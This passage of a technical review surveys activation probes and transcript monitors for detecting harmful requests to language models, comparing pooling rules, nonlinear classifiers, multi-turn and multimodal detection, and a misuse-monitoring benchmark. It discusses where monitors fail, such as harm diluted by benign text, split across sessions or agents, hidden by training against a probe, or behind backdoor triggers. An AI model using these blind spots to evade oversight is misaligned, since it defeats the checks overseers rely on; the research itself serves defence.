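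A stricter rule requiring evidence from separate places would miss short harmful passages. In the earlier example, eight non-overlapping windows would give the 50-token passage a score of about 0.56 instead of 3, because the passage fills only three windows completely. A 30-token passage would score slightly below 0 and go undetected. Similarly, He and colleagues found that detection improved when they raised K from 4 to 8 but declined at 16. They attribute the decline to weak windows that dilute the evidence, and they list dilution by harmless text among the remaining risks.

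The new rule also did not eliminate false alarms triggered by vocabulary. The probes and a fine-tuned language model all did worse than on the main tests when given 448 harmless prompts that mention dangerous organisms or toxins in contexts such as crossword clues and spelling corrections. Most of the probes also flagged requests for advice on playing a video game about spreading a disease.

### Labels for each part of a conversation

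The weighted loss and top-K pooling are both meant to locate the harm using a label for the whole exchange. Reflection AI, a developer of open models, labelled the parts directly. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, November 2026) describes the resulting probe for the company's Beam model. A language model divided more than 50,000 training conversations into over a million labelled chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation. Chunks with an uncertain label were used only as context.

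The probe has about 350,000 parameters. It transforms each activation with a small nonlinear layer and passes the result to a recurrent network, which keeps a running memory of the conversation and updates it at every token. The score for a chunk is the highest token score in it. The thresholds in the table are those that flagged at most 5% or 1% of harmless conversations in a separate validation set:

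| Detector | Harmful chunks flagged, 5% setting | Harmless chunks flagged, 5% setting | Harmful chunks flagged, 1% setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI's probe | 93.1% | 10.83% | 65.0% |
| Similar probe without memory | 83.3% | 8.74% | 50.3% |
| Attention pooling over the conversation so far | 88.4% | 16.73% | 43.4% |
| Kimi K3, reading the text | 72.7% | 7.21% | 27.7% |

The probe's 93.1% is a strong result, but the probe also raised many false alarms on individual chunks. These were concentrated in conversations that also contained harm, where it flagged 21.0% of the harmless chunks, compared with 0.80% in entirely harmless conversations. Some may not be errors, because Alfano and colleagues found that many of the flagged chunks seemed harmful despite their labels. Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from Moonshot AI, judged each chunk in a single call with a general instruction,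 so the comparison does not show the best a language model could do.

Attention pooling was the least accurate of the six kinds of probe at locating harmful chunks. One likely reason is that it averages over the whole conversation so far, so a long harmless history can dilute a new harmful request. A harmful request can also keep the score high after the model has refused. Attention pooling came much closer to the other probes when the task was only to detect whether a conversation contained any harm.

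The labels also made a large difference. Alfano and colleagues trained the same recurrent probe once with chunk labels and once with a single label per conversation. They scored detection at false-positive rates up to 10%, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At one learning rate, the probe scored 0.900 at locating harmful requests when trained with chunk labels, compared with 0.641 with conversation labels. Conversation labels were slightly better for identifying which conversations contained harm, scoring 0.958 compared with 0.947. The pattern was the same at other learning rates. Chunk labels are therefore most useful when a system must act at the right moment, for instance by refusing the harmful part of a mixed request and answering the rest.

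The probe raised fewer false alarms in long harmless sessions than it would if its errors were independent. At the 5% setting, it flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the longest of which had more than a million tokens. If it made just one independent error per 100,000 tokens on average, it would flag about 63% of 100,000-token sessions and nearly all million-token sessions. Its errors in ordinary coding work must either be much rarer than that or occur in clusters.

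### When the mean does better

Weighted or selective rules do not always improve on the mean. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, October 2026) compared attention pooling with the mean on replies that a safety classifier had labelled safe or unsafe. Its probes use each activation's angles to a fixed set of examples instead of the activation itself, so that one probe can work on several models. With these features, attention pooling did worse than the mean, most clearly on long replies from one of the two datasets.

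The result does not count against attention pooling in general, since the two rules performed about equally well on ordinary activations. The training set for each dataset had only 600 prompts, and unsafe replies were uncommon, so the probe had few examples for learning which tokens mattered. Giving the two classes equal weight in training narrowed the gap considerably but did not close it.

The mean also has an advantage when the evidence runs through the whole text, because averaging reduces noise without weakening the signal. This may be why it sometimes beat the more selective rules in He and colleagues' tests. On one set of medical dialogues, the mean scored 98.41% on their restricted AUROC with Llama 3.1 8B, while top-K pooling with the penalty scored 91.11%. A service that receives both short requests and long documents might need more than one rule.

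### How far a linear token score can go

The clearest evidence that pooling can overcome dilution comes from two linear probes in the Gemini experiments. Both score tokens and train the same way, and they differ only in how they pool the scores. Replacing the mean with the highest exponential average cut the share of long harmful inputs missed from 99.13% to 1.73%. Each token's score still has a flat boundary, so the flat boundary did not cause most of those misses. The change also raised false alarms from 0.5% to 13.55% on long harmless inputs, and from 8.20% to 75.41% on harmless conversations about security. Anthropic's low flag rate on real traffic suggests that a linear token score can produce fewer false alarms with suitable training and a second classifier to check suspicious cases.

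A maximum avoids the dilution argument because it does not average the parts. If text A comes before text B and the token scores stay the same, then

score of A and B together = the larger of score(A) and score(B)

so a harmful part that the detector would flag alone remains flagged, however much harmless text surrounds it. In a real model, the earlier text can change the activations of a later harmful passage, and detection in the tests by Alfano and colleagues did decline as the preceding text grew longer. The conversations also differed in content, so length may not be the only cause.

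The same equation means that if the maximum score flags neither of two parts separately, it won't flag them together either, unless the model has already combined them. Harm that builds up over several messages is therefore harder to catch than a harmful request inside a long document. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose missed 3.03% of long harmful inputs, but 26.25% of conversations that became harmful only over several turns.

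## Nonlinear boundaries in activation space

Detectors can differ in which activations they pool into a score and in whether their boundary is flat or curved. In Schwarz's tests on matched pairs, curved boundaries ranked requests no better than flat ones, but those classifiers were trained on only 200 prompts. Curved boundaries are more likely to help with tens of thousands of training prompts.

### Polynomial classifiers

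Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extend the linear probe with weighted products of the numbers in an activation. With second-order terms, the score of an activation z is

s(z) = w₀ + Σ_i w_i z_i + Σ_i Σ_j w_ij z_i z_j

Third-order terms multiply three numbers at a time, and the classifiers in the main experiments go up to fifth order. A developer can stop after any order, hence the name truncated polynomial classifier.

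The products can express rules that have no linear test. Suppose that an input is harmful when exactly one of two features, A and B, is present, as in the blood transfusion example. The score A + B − 2AB, with a threshold of 0.5, sorts all four cases correctly:

| A | B | A + B | −2AB | Score | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
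| 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | no |

An activation in Gemma 3 27B has 5,376 numbers, so a separate weight for every pair would require about 29 million weights. Oldfield and colleagues instead learn 64 directions u_r for each order k and add

Σ_r λ_r (u_r · z)^k

A single direction is enough in the example because (A − B)² is also 1 when exactly one feature is present and 0 otherwise. This form reduces the whole fifth-order classifier to about 1.4 million weights.

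The researchers first train an ordinary linear probe. They then freeze its weights, train the second-order terms to improve on its predictions, and repeat this for each higher order. In use, the classifier can first calculate a probability of harm from the linear terms alone, adding the next order only if that probability isn't close enough to 0 or 1. This staged version often matched the full classifier but used only slightly more weights per prompt than a linear probe, which implies that most prompts need only the linear terms.

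Oldfield and colleagues trained and tested the classifiers on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts with many adversarial examples. It has about 86,800 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number out of 100:

| Model | Linear probe | Neural network with as many weights as the polynomial | Fifth-order polynomial | Polynomial's gain over linear |
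|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 | 0.83 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 | 1.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 | 1.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 | 0.04 |

Accuracy improved much more for some kinds of harm. In Gemma, it rose by almost 10 percentage points on prompts about individuals' private information and on prompts involving social stereotypes.

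The gain was also larger on ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts not used in training. Gemma's polynomial caught 82.2% of toxic prompts, compared with 78.7% for the linear probe, and its false-positive rate was 8.0% instead of 12.5%. The result comes from only one layer of one model, but the polynomial must have separated these prompts better, because moving a threshold raises or lowers both rates together.

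All these classifiers read the average activation of the prompt's tokens, so benign text can still dilute the harm signal. It weakens the higher-order terms most. If benign text has an activation of zero, a mixture with harmful share λ has λ times the harmful activation, and each term of order k shrinks by a factor of λ^k:

| Harmful share | First-order terms | Second-order terms | Fifth-order terms |
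|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |

The same holds for benign text elsewhere in activation space if one rewrites the polynomial in terms of distance from that text's activation. So when the harmful share is small, the classifier responds to it almost as a linear probe would, unless the higher-order weights are very large. The experiments did not vary the harmful share, so they do not test this prediction.

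### Several half-spaces over learned features

In the many-faced detector by Chen and colleagues, called a safety polytope, the nonlinear encoder turns an activation h into 16,384 features:

f = max(0, Eh + e)

The detector then classifies the input as safe if φ_k · f ≤ ξ_k for every face k of the polytope. This safe region is convex in the features, but whether it is also convex in the original activations h depends on the weights. If no φ_k has a negative weight, each face's score is a convex function of h, and the safe region is convex in h because the set where a convex function stays below a limit is convex.

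Negative weights can change this. Take an activation with a single number, h, and two features, f₁ = max(0, h) and f₂ = max(0, h − 1):

| h | f₁ | f₂ | f₁ + 2f₂ | f₁ − 2f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

With a limit of 0.5, the positive weights classify 0 as safe and both 1 and 2 as unsafe. The weights with a negative sign classify 0 and 2 as safe but their midpoint, 1, as unsafe. A polytope of this kind could detect a harmful combination of harmless parts even if the network averages those parts. Chen and colleagues do not restrict the signs of the weights, so their safe regions can be non-convex, but their experiments do not include harmful combinations of this kind.

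They tested classification on BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers in 14 categories of harm. The table gives accuracy on all categories together:

| Model | Polytope with one face | Polytope with many faces | Neural network of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 81.2% | 82.2% | 83.9% |
| Ministral 8B | 80.2% | 82.2% | 83.9% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 79.5% | 80.3% | 83.1% |

The one-face version also uses the nonlinear encoder, so the gain of 0.8 to 2.0 points comes from the extra faces and does not measure the advantage over a linear probe. The ordinary neural network scored higher than both versions. Some single categories show much larger gains, such as a rise from 50.0% to 93.6% on animal abuse with Ministral, probably because the one-face detector failed to train. Its 50% is chance level, and one face reached 93.5% on the same category with Qwen2.

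Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, replaced the encoder with a sparse autoencoder and trained a separate detector for each category. On Qwen3.5 9B, two half-spaces were the best choice in 12 of the 14 categories, with accuracies of about 95% to 99%. They say this suggests that a few linear directions can describe each category's boundary.

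Uehara and colleagues chose the number of half-spaces by grouping the harmful examples into clusters and measuring how well the clusters separated. That measure needs at least two clusters, so two was in effect the smallest number the method could choose. The result therefore does not show that one half-space would be too few.

They also tried cones, which flag activations within a certain angle of an axis. At an angle of 90° a cone is a half-space, and at smaller angles the safe region outside it is not convex. A single detector for all 14 categories was 95.6% accurate with cones and 94.0% with a polytope. Curvature probably explains little of this gap. A detector built from cylinders was 95.0% accurate even though training had shrunk 27 of its 36 radii to zero, which left mainly pairs of parallel flat boundaries. Uehara and colleagues attribute the polytope's lower score to faces whose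 weights had very different scales, a problem that the other two designs avoid. When they trained a separate detector for each category, cones averaged 97.0% and polytopes 96.9% across the twelve categories with results for both.

### The harm score across layers

HERALD, a detector that Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) describe in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, classifies prompts by how their harm scores change from layer to layer. The score at each layer is the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and that layer's harm direction. The direction is a difference in means, adjusted for variation among prompts with the same label.

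On harmful prompts, the score tends to rise steadily through the layers, while on benign ones it stays flat or fluctuates. HERALD summarises this pattern in seven features:

- the score at the last layer
- the average score over all layers
- the rise from the first layer to the last
- how sharply the score bends between layers
- the share of steps between layers at which it rises
- the first layer at which it exceeds a set level
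- the score at that layer

A neural network with 288 parameters classifies the prompt from these features. Mohammad and Bayazıt trained it on WildGuardMix and tested it on eight collections. The table compares its F1 scores with the best score from any of four separate safety classifiers, and the last row uses the classifier with the best average:

| Test set | HERALD on OLMo2 7B | HERALD on Llama 3.1 8B | Best separate classifier |
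|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 88.7 | 84.1 | 88.4 |
| HarmBench | 97.4 | 97.6 | 98.1 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 73.1 | 69.5 | 81.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 98.4 | 98.5 |
| ToxicChat | 74.6 | 64.9 | 78.9 |
| WildGuardMix | 87.9 | 86.3 | 86.8 |
| WildJailbreak | 98.4 | 95.8 | 96.9 |
| XSTest | 95.8 | 93.7 | 93.9 |
| Average | 89.3 | 86.3 | 87.8 |

In Mohammad and Bayazıt's results, HERALD beat every separate classifier on WildJailbreak only when it ran on OLMo2, although they write that it did so on every model.

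In the three models compared, logistic regression on the same seven features had an average score 0.9 to 1.0 points lower than HERALD's nonlinear network. Using the other layers as well as the last one added 1.5 to 1.9 points, so HERALD gains more from the additional activations than from a nonlinear boundary.

The same researchers also trained several classifiers on the last layer's activation alone. In all four models, a small neural network scored 0.4 to 1.7 points below a linear score along the harm direction, so a curved boundary did not improve detection from a single activation in this test.

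None of the eight collections varies the harmful share of a prompt, but a separate test on Llama added benign text after harmful prompts. HERALD's F1 score fell from 86.3 without added text to 85.0 with 50 extra tokens and 81.5 with 200. A version that used the highest score at any layer fell less, from 85.9 to 83.8. Both versions read only the last token, so neither checks the harmful passage directly. The test did not include a single-layer probe, so it does not show whether the pattern across layers resists dilution better than one layer's score. The added text was also short compared with the inputs of several hundred thousand tokens on which Google tested its Gemini probes.

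### Training a model against its probes

Developers can use a detector to train the model as well as monitor it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trains models with a penalty on activations that a probe classes as harmful. A second penalty keeps the model's behaviour on ordinary requests close to the original. The experiments on harmfulness used Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusal direction removed, because both readily answered harmful requests.

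The researchers compared a linear probe with a 16-face polytope over nonlinear features. When they kept the probe fixed, training drove the penalty to zero, but the replies remained harmful, scoring above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, which rates harmfulness from 0 to 1. Training had moved the activations across the boundary without changing the models' behaviour enough, and a curved boundary did not prevent this. Updating the probe after every training step worked much better for both kinds.

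In Llama, the updated polytope reduced harmful replies more than the linear probe did at the same level of performance on ordinary tasks. The two detected harm about equally well before training, so better initial detection does not explain the difference. Having 16 constraints may matter more than having a curved boundary. In a similar experiment on honesty with Qwen3 14B, the honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, to 0.70 with the nonlinear polytope, and to 0.75 with a polytope whose faces were flat in the original activations.

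Training against a probe could teach a model to hide harm from all probes. To test for this, the researchers fitted new linear probes to the trained models and measured their AUROC on new examples:

| Model | Before training | After training against a linear probe | After training against a nonlinear polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

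Harm therefore remained linearly detectable even after training against a nonlinear detector. But the examples came from a fixed collection of replies, so the result shows that the models still represent harm in text they did not write. It is weaker evidence that a probe would catch the harmful replies the trained models still write.

The trained models also gave explicit refusals in at most 1% of their replies to harmful prompts. More often, they treated the request as harmless, gave an answer with no usable content, or produced broken text. A detector can thus reduce harmful answers without making a model refuse.

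### A cryptographic limit on probes

A nonlinear probe can express many more rules than a linear one, but it still has to learn the right rule from examples. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that there are some rules no practical probe can learn. The argument concerns a misaligned model that behaves badly only on certain inputs, called triggers.

It assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. This standard assumption in cryptography implies that pseudorandom functions exist. A pseudorandom function uses a secret key to produce outputs that no efficient method can distinguish from random without the key.

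Suppose an input is a trigger whenever such a function outputs 1. A large enough probe could memorise every labelled example in its training set but would still be right only about half the time on new inputs. If it did noticeably better, it could be used to distinguish the function efficiently from a random one, which is assumed to be impossible. The limit applies to polynomials and neural networks as much as to linear probes, because it depends on what can be learned from examples, not on the shape of the boundary.

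Haralambiev argues that the result extends from inputs to activations because a model computes its activations efficiently from the input. This step is doubtful, because the model's weights contain the key. If the model's reply depends on the trigger, the model must compute whether the trigger is present, and a probe could then read the answer from the activations. The argument is more convincing for layers before that computation.

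The trigger in Haralambiev's experiment is a question about weight loss, which anyone can recognise, so it is much simpler than a cryptographically hard trigger. Two versions of Mistral 7B learned to give hostile replies to such questions, one directly and the other after reasoning that presented the hostility as protecting the user. Across three ranges of layers, linear probes for deceptive intent flagged the first version in 96% to 100% of cases and the second in 21% to 67%. They also flagged the original, harmless model in 33% to 83%, so they did not single out the second version. This suggests that a probe for deception can miss harmful behaviour that the model's reasoning presents as justified.

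Ordinary mixed inputs don't meet the theorem's condition either, because recognizing the harm in them doesn't require a secret key. For example, a reader can see without one that almond cake is dangerous for a guest with a nut allergy. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a probe cannot learn such cases. But here too, a flexible probe can fit its training data perfectly and still fail on new inputs.

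### Curvature, capacity and training data

Classifier size alone does not explain the reported gains. In HERALD, networks with up to about 1,300 parameters scored within 0.1 points of the one with 288. Oldfield and colleagues found diminishing returns when they extended the polynomial to the tenth order in an experiment with Gemma. But some capacity is necessary, because polynomials with only one direction per order did not reliably beat a linear probe.

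The choice of layer can matter as much as curvature. In the main comparison by Oldfield and colleagues, the polynomial probe led the linear probe by 1.24 points at layer 16 of Llama 3.2 3B. In their wider search, the linear probe scored 84.62 at layer 12, slightly more than the polynomial had scored at layer 16. The polynomial scored 84.78 at layer 12, a lead of 0.16 points.

Changing the data affected scores much more than making the classifier nonlinear. On prompts held out from WildGuardMix's training set, the linear probes scored 95.1 to 97.8 and the polynomials 97.2 to 98.3. On the separate test set, both kinds of classifier lost between 9 and 13 points. Mohammad and Bayazıt found that HERALD's score on HarmBench also fell by 9 to 13 points when they trained it on Aegis instead of WildGuardMix. That loss is about ten times the gain from HERALD's nonlinear network, though the two training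 sets may differ in size as well as content.

Curvature itself probably helps when there is plenty of training data, but usually by no more than about one point. This is compatible with Schwarz's results, because a hyperplane can fit 200 training prompts perfectly but could not fit the roughly 69,000 that Oldfield and colleagues used. A polynomial should have its clearest advantage on harm that follows an exclusive-or rule, but none of these test sets isolates such cases.

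## Detecting harm that exists only in the combination

Suppose a detector scores each part of an input separately and takes the highest score. It can flag almond cake for a guest with a nut allergy only if it would also flag the cake or the allergy alone. If 1,000 conversations mention almond cake and 5 of them also mention a guest with the allergy, a detector that catches those 5 by flagging the cake also flags the other 995. Better training data or a different threshold cannot prevent this, because neither part's score depends on the other part.

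A detector therefore needs to read something that depends on both parts, such as an activation in which the model has already combined them. If the parts arrive in different messages, the detector also needs some memory of the earlier ones. If only the user's goal connects the messages, the detector may need to estimate that goal explicitly.

Detectors often miss harm that exists only in the combination, even when all the parts are in one input. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) tested detectors on inputs that joined images that are safe separately but unsafe together. Four commercial moderation services flagged only 10% to 30% of the unsafe combinations. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model, flagged 71%, but it also flagged 10% of the safe ones. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) found that models could reliably interpret a harmless image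 and a harmless caption but often failed to connect them. Training detectors on labelled examples helped with similar examples, but the improvement transferred poorly to other kinds of harm.

### Four versions of each image and request

Lee and colleagues tested whether a linear direction can detect a harmful combination. They used two vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, after training them to refuse such combinations. The test material came from SIUO, a benchmark of 167 items in which an image and a request are each harmless but unsafe together. For every item, they also replaced the image, the request, or both with something unrelated and harmless:

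| Image | Request | Examples per item | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 1 | yes |
| Original | Replaced | 2 | no |
| Replaced | Original | 2 | no |
| Replaced | Replaced | 1 | no |

This gave 1,002 examples. For each one, Lee and colleagues averaged the activations of the text tokens after the image. They fitted directions on 498 examples and tested them on the other 504, keeping all six examples from an item in the same half. The table shows how well some of the directions separated the harmful combination from the other three, at whichever layer worked best:

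| Method | AUROC, Qwen2.5-VL 7B | AUROC, LLaVA 1.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Four random directions | 0.678 | 0.669 |
| Difference in means | 0.829 | 0.845 |
| Logistic regression | 1.000 | 0.899 |
| Difference in means, adjusted for variation | 1.000 | 0.966 |

The paper's abstract gives the highest AUROC as 0.99. The random directions probably score above 0.5 partly because a classifier could use all four together and because the figures come from the best of several layers. The plain difference in means is therefore only a modest improvement on chance, but the better-fitted directions detected harmful combinations in new items almost perfectly.

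These results show that a linear probe can detect a combination, but not that the network represents the combination as a separate feature. Let h₀ be the activation when both parts are replaced, τ the change from using the original image, ρ the change from using the original request, and ξ any further change that occurs only when both are present. Then

harmful average = h₀ + τ + ρ + ξ

harmless average = h₀ + ⅖τ + ⅖ρ

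because two of the five harmless examples contain the original image and two contain the original request. Subtracting gives

difference in means = ξ + ⅗(τ + ρ)

This direction mixes the interaction, ξ, with the effects of the separate parts. A probe can reach an AUROC of 1 when ξ is zero, because a linear test for "A and B" needs only the sum of the two parts' effects.

The original images and requests may also differ from their replacements in style, so a probe could count how many of the two parts are original. One can isolate the interaction, ξ, by taking the activation for the harmful version, subtracting those for the two partly replaced versions, and adding the one for the fully replaced version. Lee and colleagues also computed this direction, but their detection results do not include it.

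A stricter test would pair the image from one harmful item with the request from another, provided that the new pair is harmless. Every part would be an original, so counting originals would not help. If the network only added the effects of the parts, the two matched pairs would have the same total score as the two mismatched pairs, as in the exclusive-or proof. A linear probe could therefore separate them only by detecting an interaction between image and request.

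### Where the combination forms

Smaller changes to the input make such shortcuts less likely to work. Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, built 57 pairs of image-and-request combinations that differ in one word of the request and 60 that differ in one small region of the image. Every image and request is harmless alone, but one combination in each pair is unsafe, for example because a traffic light is red instead of green. They asked three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters whether each combination was safe.

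The models often identified the hazard but still misclassified the image's safety. They answered a factual question about the changed region correctly for both images in 48 to 51 of the 60 image pairs, but classified the safety of both correctly in only 15 to 28. In total, they labeled 78 unsafe images as safe, and for 61 of those they had answered the factual question correctly.

To find where the verdict forms, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues copied activations from the safe input into the model's run on the unsafe one. In early layers, the verdict changed most when they copied activations for the word or region that differed between the inputs. In middle layers, copying those for the text after it had the largest effect, and in later layers, those for the last token did. In the largest model, this shift to the last token happened at about layer 45 of 64. A probe on the last token at a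 much earlier layer might therefore miss a harmful combination that the model recognises later.

One direction largely controlled the verdict once it had reached the last token. A direction computed from the image pairs changed the verdicts on the text pairs, and vice versa. Each image pair shares a request and each text pair shares an image, so a direction that tracked only one kind of content would be unlikely to transfer. This suggests, more strongly than the SIUO result does, that a single direction can represent a judgement about the combination.

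But a probe along this direction would probably share many of the model's mistakes. When a model detected a hazard but still classified the input as safe, the last token's representation had moved too little along the direction. The information had been lost between the image and the text after it. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues recovered 32 of 59 missed hazards by increasing that text's attention to the image tokens that pushed it most towards an unsafe verdict, while four other methods recovered at most 18. For the remaining hazards, a detector may also need to read the image tokens or do some of the combining itself.

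### How the signals change during a conversation

Harm can also build up over several messages. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) measured how the harm signal changes in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used automated attackers to generate conversations aimed at harmful goals and compared them with harmless dialogues. They computed directions from one collection of goals and tested them on another.

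At the last token of the user's message, harmful and harmless conversations became easier to separate from early to late turns, especially in the middle and later layers. The separation was best when the model had the whole conversation and generally weaker when it had only the latest message, so the earlier turns contributed to the signal. *Bleeding Pathways*, by contrast, found that the separation faded within a single reply.

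The refusal-related direction separated conversations less well and was only weakly aligned with the harmfulness direction. This fits the earlier evidence that models can represent harm without refusing. However, Husieva and Alvarez did not measure refusal directly. They computed the direction by comparing successful attacks with failed ones, and an attack can fail without a refusal, for example because the answer is unhelpful.

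The harm signal may rise because later messages state the harmful aim more openly, as Husieva and Alvarez suggest, and not because the models detect harm in the combination of harmless messages. The probes may also have learned the attackers' style, since directions from different kinds of attack had low to moderate cosine similarity and transferred unevenly. Using the same final message in the harmful and harmless conversations would isolate the effect of the earlier messages.

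### Measuring movement between turns

Another approach is to track how the activation changes from turn to turn. *NEUROFILTER* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) presents a detector of this kind for AI agents with access to private information. The detector is meant to stop people from extracting information they should not receive, including over many turns.

Let a_t be the activation after the model has processed the conversation up to turn t. The detector computes the change at each turn, which Das and Fioretto call activation velocity:

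v_t = a_t − a_{t−1}

They train a linear probe with direction w on these changes, and add up its scores:

C_t = w · v₁ + w · v₂ + … + w · v_t

The detector flags the conversation when C_t exceeds a threshold. The intermediate activations cancel in this sum, leaving

C_t = w · a_t − w · a₀

For example, if the activation's position along w starts at 0 and then moves to 2, 1 and 4, the changes are 2, −1 and 3. They add up to 4, which is the last position minus the first, so the total doesn't depend on the positions in between. It is a linear score of the current activation, measured from the starting point, and it detects a combination only if that activation includes information from the earlier messages.

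Training on the changes might still produce a better direction than training on the total displacement. In a small comparison, Das and Fioretto found that the velocity probe raised one false alarm on the type of conversation used in training but caught every attack of a different type. A probe trained on displacement made no mistakes on the first type but missed two attacks of the second. They describe this result as preliminary.

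The main test used an insurance scenario in which the agent may discuss a patient's current conditions but not their wider medical history. The probe flagged every attack within the first three of 20 turns, with few false alarms. But the dataset had only 80 conversations, and half were used for training. Such early detection also suggests that the probe responded more to how the attacks began, or what they asked about, than to harm that had built up over many turns.

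A harder test used 450 benign conversations and 450 harmful ones made up of individually harmless messages. Accuracy exceeded 80% after three turns and peaked above 90% in six models with 20 to 70 billion parameters. This is good evidence that a linear score can detect some harm spread over a conversation. The score would not be accurate enough to block ordinary traffic by itself, because 90% accuracy could mean flagging one in ten harmless conversations.

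The direction also has to match the kind of harm. A probe trained on general harmful prompts was at most 65% accurate at recognising improper requests for private information in the insurance scenario. In one model, the directions for privacy violations in insurance and in appointment scheduling had an average cosine similarity of about 0. A service that faces many kinds of harm may therefore need several probes, and each one adds false alarms.

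### Monitors that read the whole transcript

A separate language model can instead read the conversation and judge where it is heading. *THRD* (2026) describes a monitor that infers the user's cumulative intent, partly from whether the earlier messages progress towards a harmful goal. Such a monitor has to decide whether and when to act. The grading scale in *TRACE* (2026) distinguishes a conversation that is moving towards harm, but whose current message is still safe to answer, from one in which a helpful answer would itself be harmful.

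*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measures this timing for AI agents that use tools. The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts. In some, a user pursues a harmful goal through requests that each seem harmless. In others, an agent encounters a prompt injection in a tool's output.

A flag counts as well timed if it comes within the harm window. The window opens at the agent's first message committing to anything harmful and closes when the agent carries out the harmful goal, which the benchmark places at the first tool call after the agent commits to that goal. If the window runs from message 18 to message 27, a monitor gets credit for a first flag at message 20, but not for one at message 12, which is too early, or at message 30, which is too late. The median window was 10 messages long for the harmful goals pursued through several requests and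 2 for the injections.

The table shows results for four monitors that all use Gemma 4 26B. The detection and timing columns allow false alarms on at most 10% of benign transcripts:

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUROC, several requests | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag in the window | AUROC, injections | First flag in the window, injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 0.921 | 62.4% |
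| Whole conversation, judging overall intent | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 0.521 | none possible |
| Whole conversation, judging the agent's current action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 0.985 | 94.9% |
| Suspicious quotations from the conversation | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 0.990 | 90.0% |

The monitor that read only one message flagged 78.4% of harmful transcripts, and reading the whole conversation raised that to about 95%. The single-message result is high for a task in which every request is supposed to seem innocuous, probably because the agent often took a plainly harmful step before it reached the final goal. The benchmark therefore only partly tests detection of harm that no single message reveals.

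The monitor that judged overall intent failed on injections because the benign transcripts also contain malicious instructions. In those transcripts the agent refuses the instruction and completes the user's task, so a monitor has to check what the agent does. No threshold brought the overall-intent monitor's false-alarm rate below 63%.

Even the best monitor placed its first flag in the window for only about half of the harmful goals pursued through several requests. Nearly all the lost credit came from flags that were too early. Many of these may have been reasonable, since Pramod and colleagues found that they often fell on preparatory steps. Allowing flags up to four messages early raised the share that counted by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors they checked. But they chose the thresholds using the test transcripts, and choosing them on separate data lowered the timing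 scores for these goals by about 12 points on average.

The location of the window is also uncertain. Language models marked the message where each window opened in these transcripts, and two models marked exactly the same message in only 67.5% of 40 cases.

Pramod and colleagues also wrote alternative endings in which the agent refuses. When it refused at the point where the window would have opened, monitors that judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts for most of the models tested. The agent had done nothing harmful, so a system that acted on these flags would interrupt conversations the agent had already handled safely. Some operators may still want to know about the attempt, but that calls for a different response from stopping an agent in the middle of a harmful action.

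### Information that is missing from the input

A detector cannot identify a harmful combination if it never receives the parts together. If the parts arrive in separate sessions and the model keeps no memory between sessions, each session produces the same activations as a harmless conversation with the same text. A probe that reads one session at a time therefore cannot flag the combination without also flagging those harmless conversations, whatever the shape of its decision boundary.

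The same problem arises when several AI agents share a task. Pramod and colleagues point out that a monitor that reads each agent's transcript separately has the same limitation as one that reads each message separately. A company that controls all the agents can monitor their combined record. A public service could do the equivalent by linking a user's sessions, but it would then have to keep and analyse more of what people write.

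Some requests are harmful only because of an unstated fact, such as the allergy of a guest the user hasn't mentioned. Authorisation is often such a fact. A patient's doctor and an insurance agent may ask the same question about the patient's history, but only the doctor should get an answer. Das and Fioretto assume that the AI agent knows or can infer who is asking. If the input doesn't reveal this, no detector can tell the two requests apart. If nine out of ten people who send a request are authorised, the detector must either block all nine or let the tenth through.

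When a user claims to be a doctor, the model's activations can reflect the claim but not whether it is true. The service has to verify the user's role by other means, such as account permissions, and either give the result to the model or enforce the restriction separately.
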